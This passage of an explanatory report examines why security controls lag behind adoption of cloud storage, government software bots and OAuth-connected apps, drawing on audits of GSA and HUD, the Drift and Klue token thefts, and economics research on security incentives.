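In November 2019, AWS released IMDSv2, a second version of the metadata service, to protect against credential theft. Datadog's figures show that organizations were slow to adopt it. Under the first version, a program could obtain credentials with a simple web request, which a misconfigured firewall might easily pass along. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains the new procedure.

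A program must now get a secret token from the metadata service by sending a PUT request, a less common type that websites normally use for sending data. It must then include the token when it asks for credentials. AWS found that the vast majority of misconfigured firewalls do not relay PUT requests. Most SSRF flaws also don't let an attacker carry out both steps. The metadata service does not issue a token if the request is marked as forwarded from another address. By default, the packets carrying the token expire if another device tries to forward them, so they cannot leave the server.

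IMDSv2 would probably have made the Capital One attack much harder, although this rests on AWS's analysis of its own product. But IMDSv2 doesn't fix excessive permissions. An attacker who can run a program on the server can request a token like any other program, then use whatever permissions the server has. If Capital One's firewall had lacked permission to read customer files, its credentials would have been far less useful to the attacker under either version of IMDS.

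AWS described the old version as "fully secure" and left both versions on by default. Customers who wanted the full protection had to check that none of their software still needed the old version, then turn it off.

### Customer error or error-prone design?

Some commentators put the blame entirely on customers. After Rapid7's 2013 scan, ITPro's *AWS S3 problems* argued that "Amazon is not at fault here, users are". Rapid7 called a public bucket a misconfiguration by its owner. The security firm Securosis pointed out that buckets are private by default and somebody has to make them public deliberately. It also showed that Amazon was already emailing warnings to the owners of public buckets.

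As Securosis points out, somebody has to change a setting before the data becomes public. The developer in the retail example changed a permission deliberately, but didn't intend to publish customer records. A private default protects people who leave the settings alone, but it does much less for people who have to change them to do their work.

Cable and colleagues put more of the blame on the design of Amazon's S3. They counted over 100 permissions at Amazon and 14 at Google, while Alibaba offered only three states for a bucket. They could read the permissions of about a quarter of Amazon's public buckets, and 13% of these let strangers add or delete files, compared with 6% at Google. They also found 636 supposedly private buckets at Amazon that let anyone rewrite their permissions, but none at Google or Alibaba.

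The evidence for this view is weaker than it first appears. The 636 buckets were about 5% of the private Amazon buckets with readable permissions. Only 1% of the study's private Amazon buckets had readable permissions, and they were unusual to begin with, so the 5% cannot be applied to the rest. Alibaba's system was the simplest, yet 57% of its 123 public buckets with readable permissions were writable. This sample is small, but it suggests that a simple menu can still contain a dangerous option. The providers' customers may also differ in skill. Cable and colleagues found that dangerous permissions were more common among recently updated Amazon buckets than older ones, and they acknowledge that cloud services had become easier for newcomers to use.

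The case against Amazon is stronger on detection. Cable and colleagues set up 35 exposed buckets with each of three providers, and strangers began sending requests to them within 24 hours. Amazon sent its first warning after four months, and the other two providers sent none. Amazon can see the settings of every bucket without guessing names, so it could have warned customers much sooner.

Faster warnings would still not reach everyone. Third-party scanners had left notes in 4,769 public buckets warning the owners that strangers could write files there, but 46% of the owners kept uploading files as if they hadn't noticed. Public buckets that received a note in 2020 were 1.3 times as likely as comparable buckets to become private or disappear within a month. This difference is modest, and the owners who responded may have been more attentive anyway.

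Customers were responsible for the settings that exposed their data, and the OCC treated Capital One as responsible. But a customer can correct only its own storage buckets, while the provider controls the defaults, error messages and warnings, and can use them to make the same mistake harder for all its customers. That control matters more for preventing the next exposure than how much the provider is to blame.

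## How did software robots outrun the rules written for them?

The US General Services Administration (GSA) wrote a policy setting out controls for its software bots, but staff lacked the tools, and in one case the permissions, to carry them out. After auditors began asking about these controls, officials deleted several of them from the policy.

### How a bot does its work

Developers can build a bot by recording what a person does on screen or by writing a simple script, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Five Robotic Process Automation Risks to Avoid*. To build a bot that enters invoices, a developer might record a finance employee opening an email, copying the invoice number and amount, logging in to the accounting system and pasting both into a form. The developer then adds rules, such as skipping any invoice without an order number. The bot repeats these steps on a schedule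 or whenever an employee starts it.

The bot needs a login, either its own or that of the employee who runs it, whom GSA calls the bot's custodian. With the employee's login, the bot can do anything the employee is allowed to do, and the accounting system's records may not show which of them made an entry. A separate account makes the bot's work easier to trace, but somebody has to limit the account's permissions and close it when the bot is no longer used.

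Programmers conventionally connect two systems by building an interface between them, so the owners of both systems usually hear about the project and can review it. A bot instead uses the screens that already exist. Brás, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Business, IT, and Human Capital*, call this "non-intrusive integration with legacy systems" and count it among the defining features of robotic process automation (RPA). It makes bots quick and cheap to add to old software that nobody wants to alter, but the owner of an accounting system may never learn that one of its users is a bot.

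The number of bots in US federal agencies more than doubled in a year, from 219 in fiscal year 2019 to 460 in fiscal year 2020, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal RPA Program Maturity Saw 70% Increase in FY20*.

### The controls GSA never carried out

GSA helped lead this growth. In 2019 it founded the Federal RPA Community of Practice to help other agencies adopt bots. The network's 2020 guide to controls recommended a robust monitoring system and warned that because a single automation could process tens of thousands of transactions, an error in its logic could do a lot of damage.

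By December 2022, GSA had 119 active bots and 24 retired ones. The GSA Office of Inspector General (OIG), the agency's independent auditor, examined the program between October 2022 and March 2024 and tested the agency against a March 2020 policy.

| Rule in the 2020 policy | Purpose | What the auditors found | What GSA did with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline monitoring | Alert managers if a bot reads, writes or moves more data than it should | GSA never developed the ability to do it | Deleted it |
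| Weekly log review | Find errors in a bot's logic or processing | Custodians never had access to the logs | Deleted it |
| Annual review | Decide whether a bot may keep running | GSA did not complete the reviews | Deleted it |
| Updated system security plans | Record which bots use a system and what data they move | None of 16 plans met the rule | Made it a list of "suggested actions" |

A system security plan describes how an organization protects an IT system, including every connection to it. The auditors chose 20 active bots and read the plans for the 16 systems those bots used. Seven plans did not mention bots. Ten failed to list and authorize the non-human accounts that bots used to log in.

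The auditors did not project these results to the rest of the agency, but bots used only 21 GSA systems. Even if the other five plans followed the rule, about three-quarters of the 21 would have broken it.

The people who ran each system were responsible for its plan, but the RPA managers knew which bots used the system. The policy required the RPA managers to make sure that the plans were up to date. Their security officials told the auditors that this was beyond the program's responsibilities, resources and authority, although one of them later agreed that the program should track the updates.

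### Changing the rules to match practice

In February 2023, four months after the audit began, GSA published a revised policy that no longer contained the three monitoring rules. RPA managers and staff had told the auditors that many of the security requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in the policy. GSA's chief information security officer approved the new version. Officials weakened the rule on system security plans after they learned during the audit that the plans were deficient.

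A policy needs to change when it demands something impossible. Rules that nobody follows give managers and outsiders false assurance, and deleting them at least makes the policy describe what the agency actually does. Managers writing the first rules for a new technology will also make mistakes, since they have little experience of what can go wrong or how much work each check involves.

But some of the requirements described as "unrealistic" were much harder to meet than others. Baseline monitoring required a technical system that GSA did not have. Custodians could not review logs because they lacked access, which GSA could presumably have given them. It could also have kept the weekly review for bots that handled Social Security numbers and dropped it for those that sent reminders. The auditors objected that GSA made its changes in reaction to their questions, without fully assessing what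 the program needed. In some cases, they wrote, managers "chose to weaken controls rather than ensure that existing controls were followed".

Deleting a rule also distorts the measurement of a control gap. Before February 2023, no bot received the required weekly log review. After that, the policy no longer required the review, so a compliance check would have found nothing wrong, even though nobody had started reading the logs.

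GSA agreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations but disputed parts of the finding. It said the policy updates had ensured that bots operate securely from the start and continue to do so. It also rejected the auditors' warning that a bot might delete thousands of records before anyone noticed. GSA said its controls made this "technically impossible" because a bot could delete or overwrite data only if someone had specifically programmed it to.

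That protection would stop a bot from acting outside its instructions, but it would do less about a mistake in the instructions themselves. If a developer programs a bot to overwrite old addresses and matches them to the wrong customers, the bot is still following its instructions. A log review is meant to find this kind of error. The auditors replied that their warning was background from the guide by GSA's own network. They did not report that any GSA bot had leaked or destroyed data.

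GSA did give way on the security plans. It told the auditors that it would again require them to cover bots.

### Access that outlasted the bots

When GSA retired a bot, the people who had run it often kept their access to it. The 24 retired bots had 56 custodians, and auditors found that GSA had not removed access within 14 days for 55 of them. Two kept access for more than four months to a bot that handled personal information, including Social Security numbers, and seven kept access to a similar bot for almost ten months. Eight of the 55 still had access when the auditors checked, and GSA removed it promptly after the auditors pointed this out.

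GSA objected to the 14-day test, saying its access policy only required staff to notify account managers within 14 days that an account was no longer needed. The auditors' own summary of the policy describes the rule in much the same way, so the figure of 55 may overstate how many cases broke it. Still, delays of four and ten months are hard to defend on either reading. GSA also said it disabled retired bots promptly, which would reduce the risk from leftover access to the bots but not from leftover access to the systems behind them.

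The program's 13 developers had also worked on the retired bots, and its director said that GSA had not removed any developer's access to these bots or the associated systems, which held financial, procurement and personal data. The director said nobody had considered how to retire a bot when the program started. The program's purpose was to build bots, and a shutdown procedure becomes necessary only when the first ones are no longer useful.

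In June 2023, GSA introduced a process that gave staff 30 days to remove a custodian's access. The process did not cover developers, and GSA had not added it to the RPA policy.

### Which recommendations are still open?

Four of the seven recommendations were still open on March 31, 2026, according to GSA's *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026). The agency had planned to complete them by July 31, 2025, but moved the date to August 31, 2026. GSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) lists the same four. GSA OIG's *Audit Reports* lists no follow-up review of the bot security audit among the office's publications from late August to November 10, 2026, so it is unclear whether GSA met the new date.

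The three recommendations no longer listed as open asked GSA to write procedures. They covered security plans in the approval of bots, the controls that system owners should consider, and the removal of access. The open ones ask it to do the following:

- assess its whole RPA policy, including whether the monitoring controls work
- set up a way to enforce the policy
- check the existing security plans of every system that bots use, and update them where they don't address access by bots
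- check whether the security controls in those plans need updating

These tasks take more work than writing a procedure. Two of them deal with systems that bots were already using, which a new approval rule doesn't affect. The other two deal with the monitoring and enforcement that had failed. More than a year and a half after the audit, GSA had apparently made more progress on improving its rules than on checking whether anyone followed them.

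### How much time did the bots save?

GSA reported in 2020 that just over 70 bots were saving it more than 240,000 hours of work a year. That is roughly 3,400 hours per bot, the same average a program manager gave in GovCIO Media & Research's *GSA's RPA Success Story Provides a Template for Widespread Agency Adoption*. The goal had been 2,000 hours per bot, about one employee's working year.

In November 2023, the auditors reported that GSA had not verified these savings with the people who used the bots or tracked what the bots cost. They called the 240,000-hour figure inaccurate and unreliable. The bots may still have saved a great deal of time, but GSA could not show how much.

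GSA has since corrected this. In GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026), published in June, the auditors examined GSA's documents, did limited testing and concluded that no further action was necessary. Their review covered the measurement of savings and costs, not security. GSA therefore finished the work on measuring benefits while most of the security recommendations were still open, although the savings audit had come about eight months earlier and made only two recommendations.

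The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had a smaller program with a much larger known error in its reported results. HUD's chief information officer reported 14 bots in use by March 2022, with savings of 13,644 hours a year. Evaluators from HUD's Office of Inspector General asked the offices that were supposed to be using the bots. Their report, *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023), counted seven bots in use and savings of about 1,015 hours, which is 7% of the reported total and roughly half of one employee's working year. Offices had abandoned two of the other seven bots and had not yet started using three, and the remaining two were in effect duplicates in HUD's count.

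| HUD bot | Hours a year HUD reported | Hours a year its users later estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizes reports on open financial obligations | 9,100 | 952, if anyone needs it |
| Emails a survey to grant recipients | 2,100 | 24 |
| Three bots for internal billing | 1,500 | 500 |

These five bots made up 93% of the reported savings. The first took about three years to develop, and by then staff had processed the transactions by hand. HUD cut back its plans for the second during development. It applied a combined estimate for the three billing bots to each one. The chief information officer's staff relied on early estimates like these and never measured the results.

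HUD also spent at least $489,885 on a bot that was expected to save 100 hours a year. The bot would have emailed employees who were late for their IT security training, which the evaluators thought HUD's ordinary spreadsheet and email programs could have done. HUD spent another $408,238 on a bot that changes employees' roles in an IT system. That bot was expected to save 316 hours a year, at about $250 per hour saved over five years of use.

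The same lack of monitoring hid both the wasted money and the security weaknesses. HUD's RPA system could keep central logs of what every bot did, but HUD never used this function. Neither its officials nor the contractor who ran the system knew the logs were missing. As a result, HUD OIG found, the chief information officer's staff did not notice that at least two bots didn't work and that another was running in an environment meant for development and testing. One employee still had access to the system more than two years after HUD abandoned the project that required that access.

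HUD's guidelines required a bot started by an employee to use that employee's login, but one bot searched a database through a machine account. As a result, the database's records would not readily show who had made a search, and the employee might see information they had no right to see. HUD explained that the bot was older than the guidelines, but it had not revised the bot to comply. HUD OIG lists all four of its recommendations as open, including those on logs, access and logins.

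Reliable savings figures would also help an agency decide which controls are worth the time they take. Suppose a weekly log review takes half an hour per bot. For GSA's original 70 bots, that would be 70 × 52 × 0.5 = 1,820 hours a year. If the bots saved 240,000 hours, the reviews would take less than 1% of that time, and it would be hard to call them unrealistic. If GSA had overstated its savings as badly as HUD did, the true figure would be about 16,800 hours, and the reviews would take 11% of it.

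### How far the agencies resemble companies

Researchers have written much more about the benefits of RPA than about its problems. Kraus, Fißler and Schlegel (2024), in *A typology of challenges in the context of robotic process automation*, found only a few studies of the challenges of adopting it. One of these is by Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*, who interviewed professionals from various companies about bots in accounting. They identified five challenges, which the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* explains:

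- Companies use bots as a "Band-Aid" on a faulty system instead of repairing it.
- Staff can put bots to work without adequate oversight, which may lead to unauthorized activity and data breaches.
- Companies often underestimate the full cost, including maintenance and security.
- Managers have to balance central control against the freedom of departments to invent things.
- Employees who rely on a bot may forget how to do the task themselves.

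HUD's bot program had problems with oversight and cost. Forgotten skills also weaken control, because a manager can safely switch off a faulty bot only if somebody can still do its work. Users of one HUD bot that gave inaccurate results said they might go back to doing the task by hand. After several years and some staff turnover, another office might have nobody left who knows how.

Waddoups, who co-wrote the study, said in an interview with Hurst (2023), in *Q&A*, that one company had run into trouble with its external auditors because it didn't know how many bots it had. Waddoups also said that almost none of the companies in a separate survey had any framework for developing and managing bots. Some companies were probably further behind than GSA, which had a count of its bots and a detailed policy.

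Other interviews give a more favorable picture. For *RPA in Accounting Risk and Internal Control*, Kogan, Kokina and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 managers of RPA programs. They described organizations that made special risk assessments for accounting bots and monitored whether the bots worked as expected. Both accounts can be true if organizations with a dedicated RPA manager have better controls than those without one.

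However, program managers were describing their own controls, and interviews are a weak test of whether a control works in practice. A researcher who asked about GSA's controls in 2021 could truthfully have been told that its policy required weekly log reviews, but only an audit established that custodians could not open the logs.

Some companies have a central team that builds and maintains every bot, while others leave this to individual departments. Brás and colleagues recommend the decentralized approach for companies with long experience of RPA, and more central coordination for beginners. When HUD's contract for RPA services ended in 2022, the agency considered letting individual offices build their own bots with limited central oversight. Its program had made little progress by then, and only two federal employees, both with other duties, were assigned to manage it.

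GSA and HUD are useful cases mainly because their inspectors general publish their findings, while companies normally keep internal audits private. Both agencies differ from a typical company, since HUD depended heavily on contractors and GSA was an early promoter of the technology. A company may also check savings more strictly if the money comes out of a department's own budget. The controls failed for reasons less specific to government: custodians had no access to logs, system owners didn't know about the bots, and there was no plan for retiring them. Any organization that lets staff add bots without changing the underlying systems could have the same problems, but two audits and a few sets of interviews cannot show how many do.

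## Why do organizations lose track of subscriptions and connected apps?

Starting a software subscription takes a few minutes and is clearly someone's job, but ending one involves several tasks that are often nobody's job. That is why the people who ran GSA's retired bots kept their access for months. Approved software has this problem as much as the unapproved tools employees choose, because approval is normally a decision about whether to start using the software.

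### From a card payment to a forgotten account

Suppose a marketing manager buys a chatbot for the company's website with the department's card. The finance office sees a line on a statement but no contract. Five colleagues create accounts with their work email addresses and new passwords. Nobody in marketing thinks to ask the IT department to manage these accounts through the company's central sign-on. The manager then connects the chatbot to the customer database so that it can save visitors' details as sales leads.

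A year later, the manager leaves. The IT department closes the manager's email account and company login, but the chatbot isn't on its list, so the chatbot account stays open. The next manager prefers a different product and takes the old chatbot off the website. Later, someone in finance notices the monthly charge and cancels the subscription. The old chatbot's connection to the customer database may still work, but there is no longer a monthly charge to remind anyone of it.

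Ending the subscription properly would require finance to stop the payment, IT to close the accounts, and the database administrator to cut the connection. An administrator who finds an unfamiliar connection also has a reason to leave it alone, since removing it might break something a colleague still uses.

### What happens after a user clicks "Allow"

Many of these connections use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one app access to an account in another without handing over the password, as IT Brew (2025) explains. J.P. Morgan's *Integration guide*, written for developers who connect to the bank's services, lists the main stages. If the chatbot in the example connects to Salesforce, a widely used customer database, they look like this:

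1. The manager clicks "Connect" in the chatbot's settings. A Salesforce page opens and lists the permissions the chatbot wants.
2. The manager logs in to Salesforce, with a second factor such as a code from a phone if the company requires one, and clicks "Allow".
3. Salesforce sends the chatbot a short-lived code.
4. The chatbot's server exchanges this code for an access token and a refresh token, which are strings of characters that work like keys.
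5. The chatbot sends the access token with each request for data. When that token expires, the server uses the refresh token to get a new one, and nobody has to log in again.

The second factor protects only the login in step 2. A thief who copies working tokens from the supplier's server can read whatever the chatbot could read, without a password or a phone.

Refresh tokens also survive password resets, according to *OAuth Consent Abuse Bypasses MFA Through Third-Party App Permissions*, a page from the IT services company Capstone Technologies Group, though some services cancel certain tokens when a user changes their password. Deactivating the account used to approve an app will usually stop its tokens too. But companies often connect apps through an account that belongs to no particular person, so that the connection doesn't break when someone leaves. Such an account is a non-human identity,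 meaning an account or credential used by software rather than a person, and it can easily outlast both the project and the employee who set it up.

Criminals can also exploit the approval step. *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (SC Media, 2026) describes how the group tricked Salesforce users into authorizing a malicious app, which then copied data through Salesforce's normal channels. Salesforce had no technical reason to refuse the app, because a real employee had approved it. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the attackers persuaded their victims by phone, and the campaign led to data breaches at companies including Adidas and Qantas. One of Google's Salesforce systems was also a target.

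### Counting apps and outside access

Vendors of subscription management software publish averages for the number of apps per organization, but these depend heavily on which apps each vendor can see. Different vendors could correctly report very different totals for the same company. A single sign-on vendor counts the apps that customers have put behind its login. An expense software vendor counts paid apps, which leaves out free accounts. A vendor that scans for OAuth connections may count an app that one employee tried once.

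Trends are just as hard to interpret. If a sign-on seller's average rises, its customers may be buying more apps, which would widen the control gap, or bringing existing apps under control, which would narrow it. The average can also change because the seller has gained larger customers.

In September 2024, Datadog examined one kind of connection, the roles its customers use to give outside software suppliers access to their AWS accounts. A role is a set of permissions that a supplier's systems can take on when needed, for example to collect logs.

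| Per organization | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Roles for outside suppliers | 10.2 | 3 |
| Suppliers with a role | 2.4 | 2 |

The mean number of roles is much higher than the median because some organizations have very many. Ten percent of the integrations were dangerously overprivileged, meaning the supplier could read all the data in the account or take it over. That is about one per organization on average (10.2 × 0.10), though organizations with many roles probably have most of them. Another 2% of the roles lacked a safeguard called an External ID. Without it, an attacker may be able to trick the supplier's system into opening another customer's account.

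Datadog counted only suppliers whose AWS accounts it could identify, so the true numbers are probably higher for the organizations it studied. But its customers may not be typical, because a company that buys outside monitoring is already willing to give at least one supplier access.

The same study suggests that organizations are slow to remove access they no longer use. Sixty percent of AWS "IAM users", a type of account that relies on long-lived credentials, had an active key more than a year old, and over half of those users had credentials unused for more than 90 days. At least three in ten of all IAM users therefore had credentials that the organization could probably have deleted safely, although a key for a once-a-year job would also go unused for that long.

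### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to turn conversations with visitors into sales leads. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, acquired it in 2024. Drift held OAuth tokens for its customers' Salesforce systems so that it could save the leads there. Some customers had also connected Salesloft's products to other services, including Slack, Google Workspace, Amazon S3 and Microsoft Azure, and Krebs on Security reported that hackers had stolen tokens for these too.

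The attacker first got into Salesloft's GitHub account sometime between March and June 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company as saying the attacker then entered Drift's AWS systems and took the tokens. From August 8 to at least August 18, the attacker used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

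Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the attacker was mainly looking for more credentials. The attacker copied records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched them for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for the data storage company Snowflake. Customers who need help sometimes paste a password or key into a support case, so a token for a sales chatbot could give the attacker access to the systems of companies that had never used the chatbot.

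The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed timeline of what happened to it:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 12 | The attacker logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system with a stolen Drift credential |
| August 13–16 | The attacker studies how the system works and how much data it holds |
| August 17 | The attacker exports the text of support cases in just over three minutes, then deletes the export job |
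| August 20 | Salesloft cuts Drift's connections to Salesforce for all customers and posts a notice |
| August 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| September 2 | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |

Cloudflare had to write its own tools to scan the stolen text, in which it found 104 of its API tokens, which are keys that let programs use Cloudflare's services. It replaced all of them and saw no sign of misuse. Cloudflare had used Drift to let website visitors contact it, which presumably doesn't require access to every support case. It now recommends that organizations give each outside app only the access it needs.

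Customers could not easily see the theft. The attacker stole the tokens from Drift's servers, where customers had no logs of their own, then sent requests to Salesforce with valid credentials and under Drift's name. Salesforce's logs did contain clues, such as unfamiliar internet addresses and a very large export, but a company had to be collecting and watching those logs to notice them. Cloudflare acknowledges that traffic between two outside services can be difficult to record.

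The first warnings were also incomplete. Krebs on Security points out that Salesloft's August 20 notice asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention that tokens had been stolen. On August 26, Larsen and colleagues passed on Salesloft's view that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Two days later they reported that the attacker had also read email in a few Google Workspace accounts, and told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. To follow this advice, customers needed to know what they had connected to Drift. A settings page in Drift listed the connections, but it was of little use to a company that had forgotten it had Drift or no longer had anyone who could log in.

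*Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, a compilation of victims' statements, lists Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, CyberArk and several other security companies, so a lack of expertise cannot be the whole explanation. Such companies may be overrepresented because their customers expect them to disclose breaches. Of the victims that said when they learned of the theft, the first found out on August 22, two days after Salesloft cut the connections.

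One victim, the security company SpyCloud, may have been exposed through a tool it no longer used. SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes the company as "previously a customer" of Salesloft and Drift, but SpyCloud ended the token's access only after it learned of the incident. It doesn't give the date SpyCloud stopped being a customer. If that was before August 2025, the connection stayed active after the contract ended.

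### A second token theft, at Klue

In June 2026, an attacker used an old credential to steal customers' OAuth tokens from Klue, which supplies sales teams with information about competitors, and then used the tokens to copy Salesforce data. The security company Huntress, itself a victim, found that Klue had created the credential to test an integration and left it active after abandoning the integration (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*). The credential reportedly dated from a limited pilot in 2022, according to BetaKit.

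Klue's customers could have been exposed even if they had kept a perfect list of their own apps, because the forgotten access was inside their supplier. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reported that at least five security companies confirmed they were affected. One of them, Tanium, had also lost data through Drift ten months earlier. Tanium was not necessarily careless, since a company can remove one compromised app and still need dozens of others.

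Detection was much faster this time. Datadog Security Labs dates the first unusual activity to June 11, and Klue detected the intrusion on June 12. ReliaQuest, a customer that sells threat detection, had noticed the suspicious behavior first and alerted Klue. So customers can sometimes spot this kind of theft, at least if they specialize in detecting attacks. The detection still came too late to stop the attacker from copying data.

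### Old passwords at Snowflake

Companies use Snowflake to store and analyze large amounts of data. In 2024, attackers needed only usernames and passwords to steal data from its customers. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, said the attacks had potentially exposed as many as 165 companies, CyberScoop reported.

Mandiant found that the breached accounts didn't require a second login factor, still accepted passwords that malware had stolen from users' computers, and didn't limit logins to trusted locations, according to Cybersecurity Dive. At least 79.7% of the accounts the attackers used had already had credentials exposed, according to Mandiant's report, quoted by The Stack. The oldest of these exposures dated from November 2020 and the earliest sign of the attacks from April 2024, so in that case a stolen password had remained valid for about three and a half years.

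A new password or a second factor would probably have protected most of these accounts. Customers could have turned on the second factor, but Snowflake did not require it and announced plans to require it only after the thefts. Mandiant's findings cover accounts that attackers got into, so they don't show how many other Snowflake customers had the same weaknesses. A second factor would not have stopped the Drift attacker, who already had working tokens.

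### JPMorgan's objection to connected software

Four months before the Drift thefts, JPMorgan Chase's chief information security officer, Opet (2025), warned about this kind of connection in *An open letter to third-party suppliers*. Opet wrote that the bank's suppliers had suffered several security incidents over the previous three years, and that the bank had cut off some of them while it dealt with the threat. Opet argued that because many suppliers now offer their software only as an online service, customers have little choice but to depend on a few large providers, and an attack on one can spread to all its customers.

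Opet's main technical criticism is that OAuth and similar methods use tokens that give outside services a direct route to a company's internal data. Companies used to keep that data separate from the systems outsiders could reach, with several checks in between. Opet gives the example of an AI calendar service with "read only" access to company email. The service is useful, but anyone who breaks into it can read confidential messages. Opet asks suppliers to make their products secure by default and to provide continuous evidence that their controls work, and urges customers to reject such integrations until better ones exist.

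The Drift thefts followed this pattern closely, with a chatbot in place of the calendar. The danger comes more from broad permissions, tokens that last too long and suppliers that store thousands of tokens in one place than from OAuth itself. The bank uses OAuth to give outside apps limited access to accounts, as J.P. Morgan's *OAuth* page for developers explains, and the older practice of giving an app one's password was worse. Customers differ in how far they can follow Opet's advice. A supplier may redesign its product to keep JPMorgan as a customer, but a company with 50 employees that rejects the standard integration will probably have to do without it.

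IBM's *The software supply chain was always vulnerable* responds to the letter with recommendations from two IBM executives. One wants software suppliers to adopt standardized controls. The other, quoted from an earlier report, urges businesses to modernize how they manage logins and to close gaps in their use of second factors. IBM sells security products, so it benefits if companies follow this advice. Closing the gaps in second factors would have helped Snowflake's customers. Drift's customers needed narrower permissions and a way to find and cancel old tokens, so common standards for suppliers would help them only if the standards covered both.

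## Why do incentives favor adopting first and controlling later?

People who adopt a new technology usually get a visible benefit soon, while a failure may come years later and hurt somebody else. The employee with a client's deadline, the developer whose website couldn't load a photo and the GSA team that built bots were all in this position, and controls could fall behind without any of them being reckless.

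### Little credit for prevention

When a control works, nothing happens, so it is hard to reward the person who maintained it. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, whose title quotes an engineer at an auto company, Repenning and Sterman (2001) examined why companies neglect maintenance and improvement work that would more than pay for itself. They did more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals, oil and semiconductors, using interviews, observation and company records.

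In their explanation, the output of any process depends on the hours people work and on the capability of the process, meaning how much each hour produces. Maintenance, training and documentation build capability slowly, and it declines when people neglect them. A company under pressure can slide into what Repenning and Sterman call the capability trap:

1. Output falls short of the target, and managers press staff for more.
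2. Staff work longer. When they have no more hours to give, they skip maintenance, training or documentation and spend the time on production.
3. Output rises at once, because capability doesn't fall right away. Repenning and Sterman call this delay a "grace period".
4. Later, machines break down more often, or programmers struggle to fix code that nobody documented. Output drops below the target again.
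5. Managers press harder, which leaves even less time for maintenance.

In most of the organizations studied, breakdowns took time away from prevention, which led to more breakdowns. The cycle can also work in a company's favor, because fewer breakdowns leave more time to prevent the next ones.

Managers tend to learn the wrong lesson from experience. In one of the paper's examples, a manager wants six more hours of productive work per person each week. Staff find two of these hours by cutting breaks and the other four by skipping improvement work. The manager sees only the six hours of extra output, and so thinks there was three times as much slack as there was. Staff may also hide their shortcuts. Engineers at one firm called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped somebody else's problem would come to light first. Companies then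 promote the people who rescue troubled projects, and these people tend to favor others like themselves.

These cases come from factories and product development, but security controls need the same kind of work. Reading a bot's logs or closing a former employee's account takes time today, and skipping it has no visible effect for months. *The Capability Trap* (2017) also applies the theory to the fatal collapse of a highway bridge in Minnesota and to the US health care system.

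Getting out of the trap is expensive at first. When a BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, began to do more planned maintenance, its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, and the savings came later. A manager whose boss reviews costs every quarter might well have stopped. But some of the neglected work was cheap. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 on a fix its members had known how to make for eight years, and it stopped the refinery from burning off butane worth $1.5 million a year.

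The paper's best comparison comes from the chemicals company Du Pont. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted a planned maintenance program by the end of 1993, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. The plants that adopted the program may have had better managers to begin with, so it may not account for the whole difference.

### Losses that fall on others

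A company may also neglect a control because somebody else would bear the losses from a failure. Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that a system is likely to have problems when the party able to protect it is not the one who suffers if it fails. The paper's main example is fraud at cash machines. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible.

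The European banks spent more on security than American banks and still suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), attribute this to moral hazard, taking less care because someone else bears the cost. British bank staff knew that their employer would not take complaints seriously, so they became careless. The countries' banks also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the fraud came from the liability rules.

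The economist Hal Varian noticed a similar pattern among computer users. As Anderson recounts it, someone might pay $100 for software that protects their own computer but not even $1 to stop criminals from using that computer to attack Amazon or Microsoft.

In each of the four waves, outsiders bore part of the loss, or would have if something had gone wrong. With shadow IT, they were clients whose files an employee uploaded to a personal account. In the cloud, they were the people whose data Capital One held. GSA's bots worked inside systems that other teams had to protect, and the Drift thefts endangered companies that had never used Drift.

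Anderson and Moore describe a model, also by Varian, in which several parties each choose how much effort to put into protecting a shared system. Adding parties makes the system more reliable if security depends on their combined effort, but less reliable if it depends on the least careful party. A company that connects dozens of suppliers to its customer database is closer to the second case, since one old credential at Klue was enough to expose data belonging to Klue's customers.

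Suppliers have their own reasons to put security off. Software becomes more useful to each user as more people use it, so the first product to become popular may keep the market for years. Anderson argues that in such markets it can be perfectly rational to think "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A new platform also needs outside developers to write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder.

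Buyers do little to correct this because they can't easily tell a secure product from an insecure one. Anderson and Moore explain the effect with economist George Akerlof's used-car example. In their version, a town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might at first offer the average, $1,500. But nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only bad cars are left and the price falls to about $1,000. Similarly, a software company that spends more on security may be unable to charge more for it.

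Anderson and Moore write that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. Their theory and examples make it plausible that incentives matter a great deal, but don't establish how often each causes failures.

### The rewards of fashion

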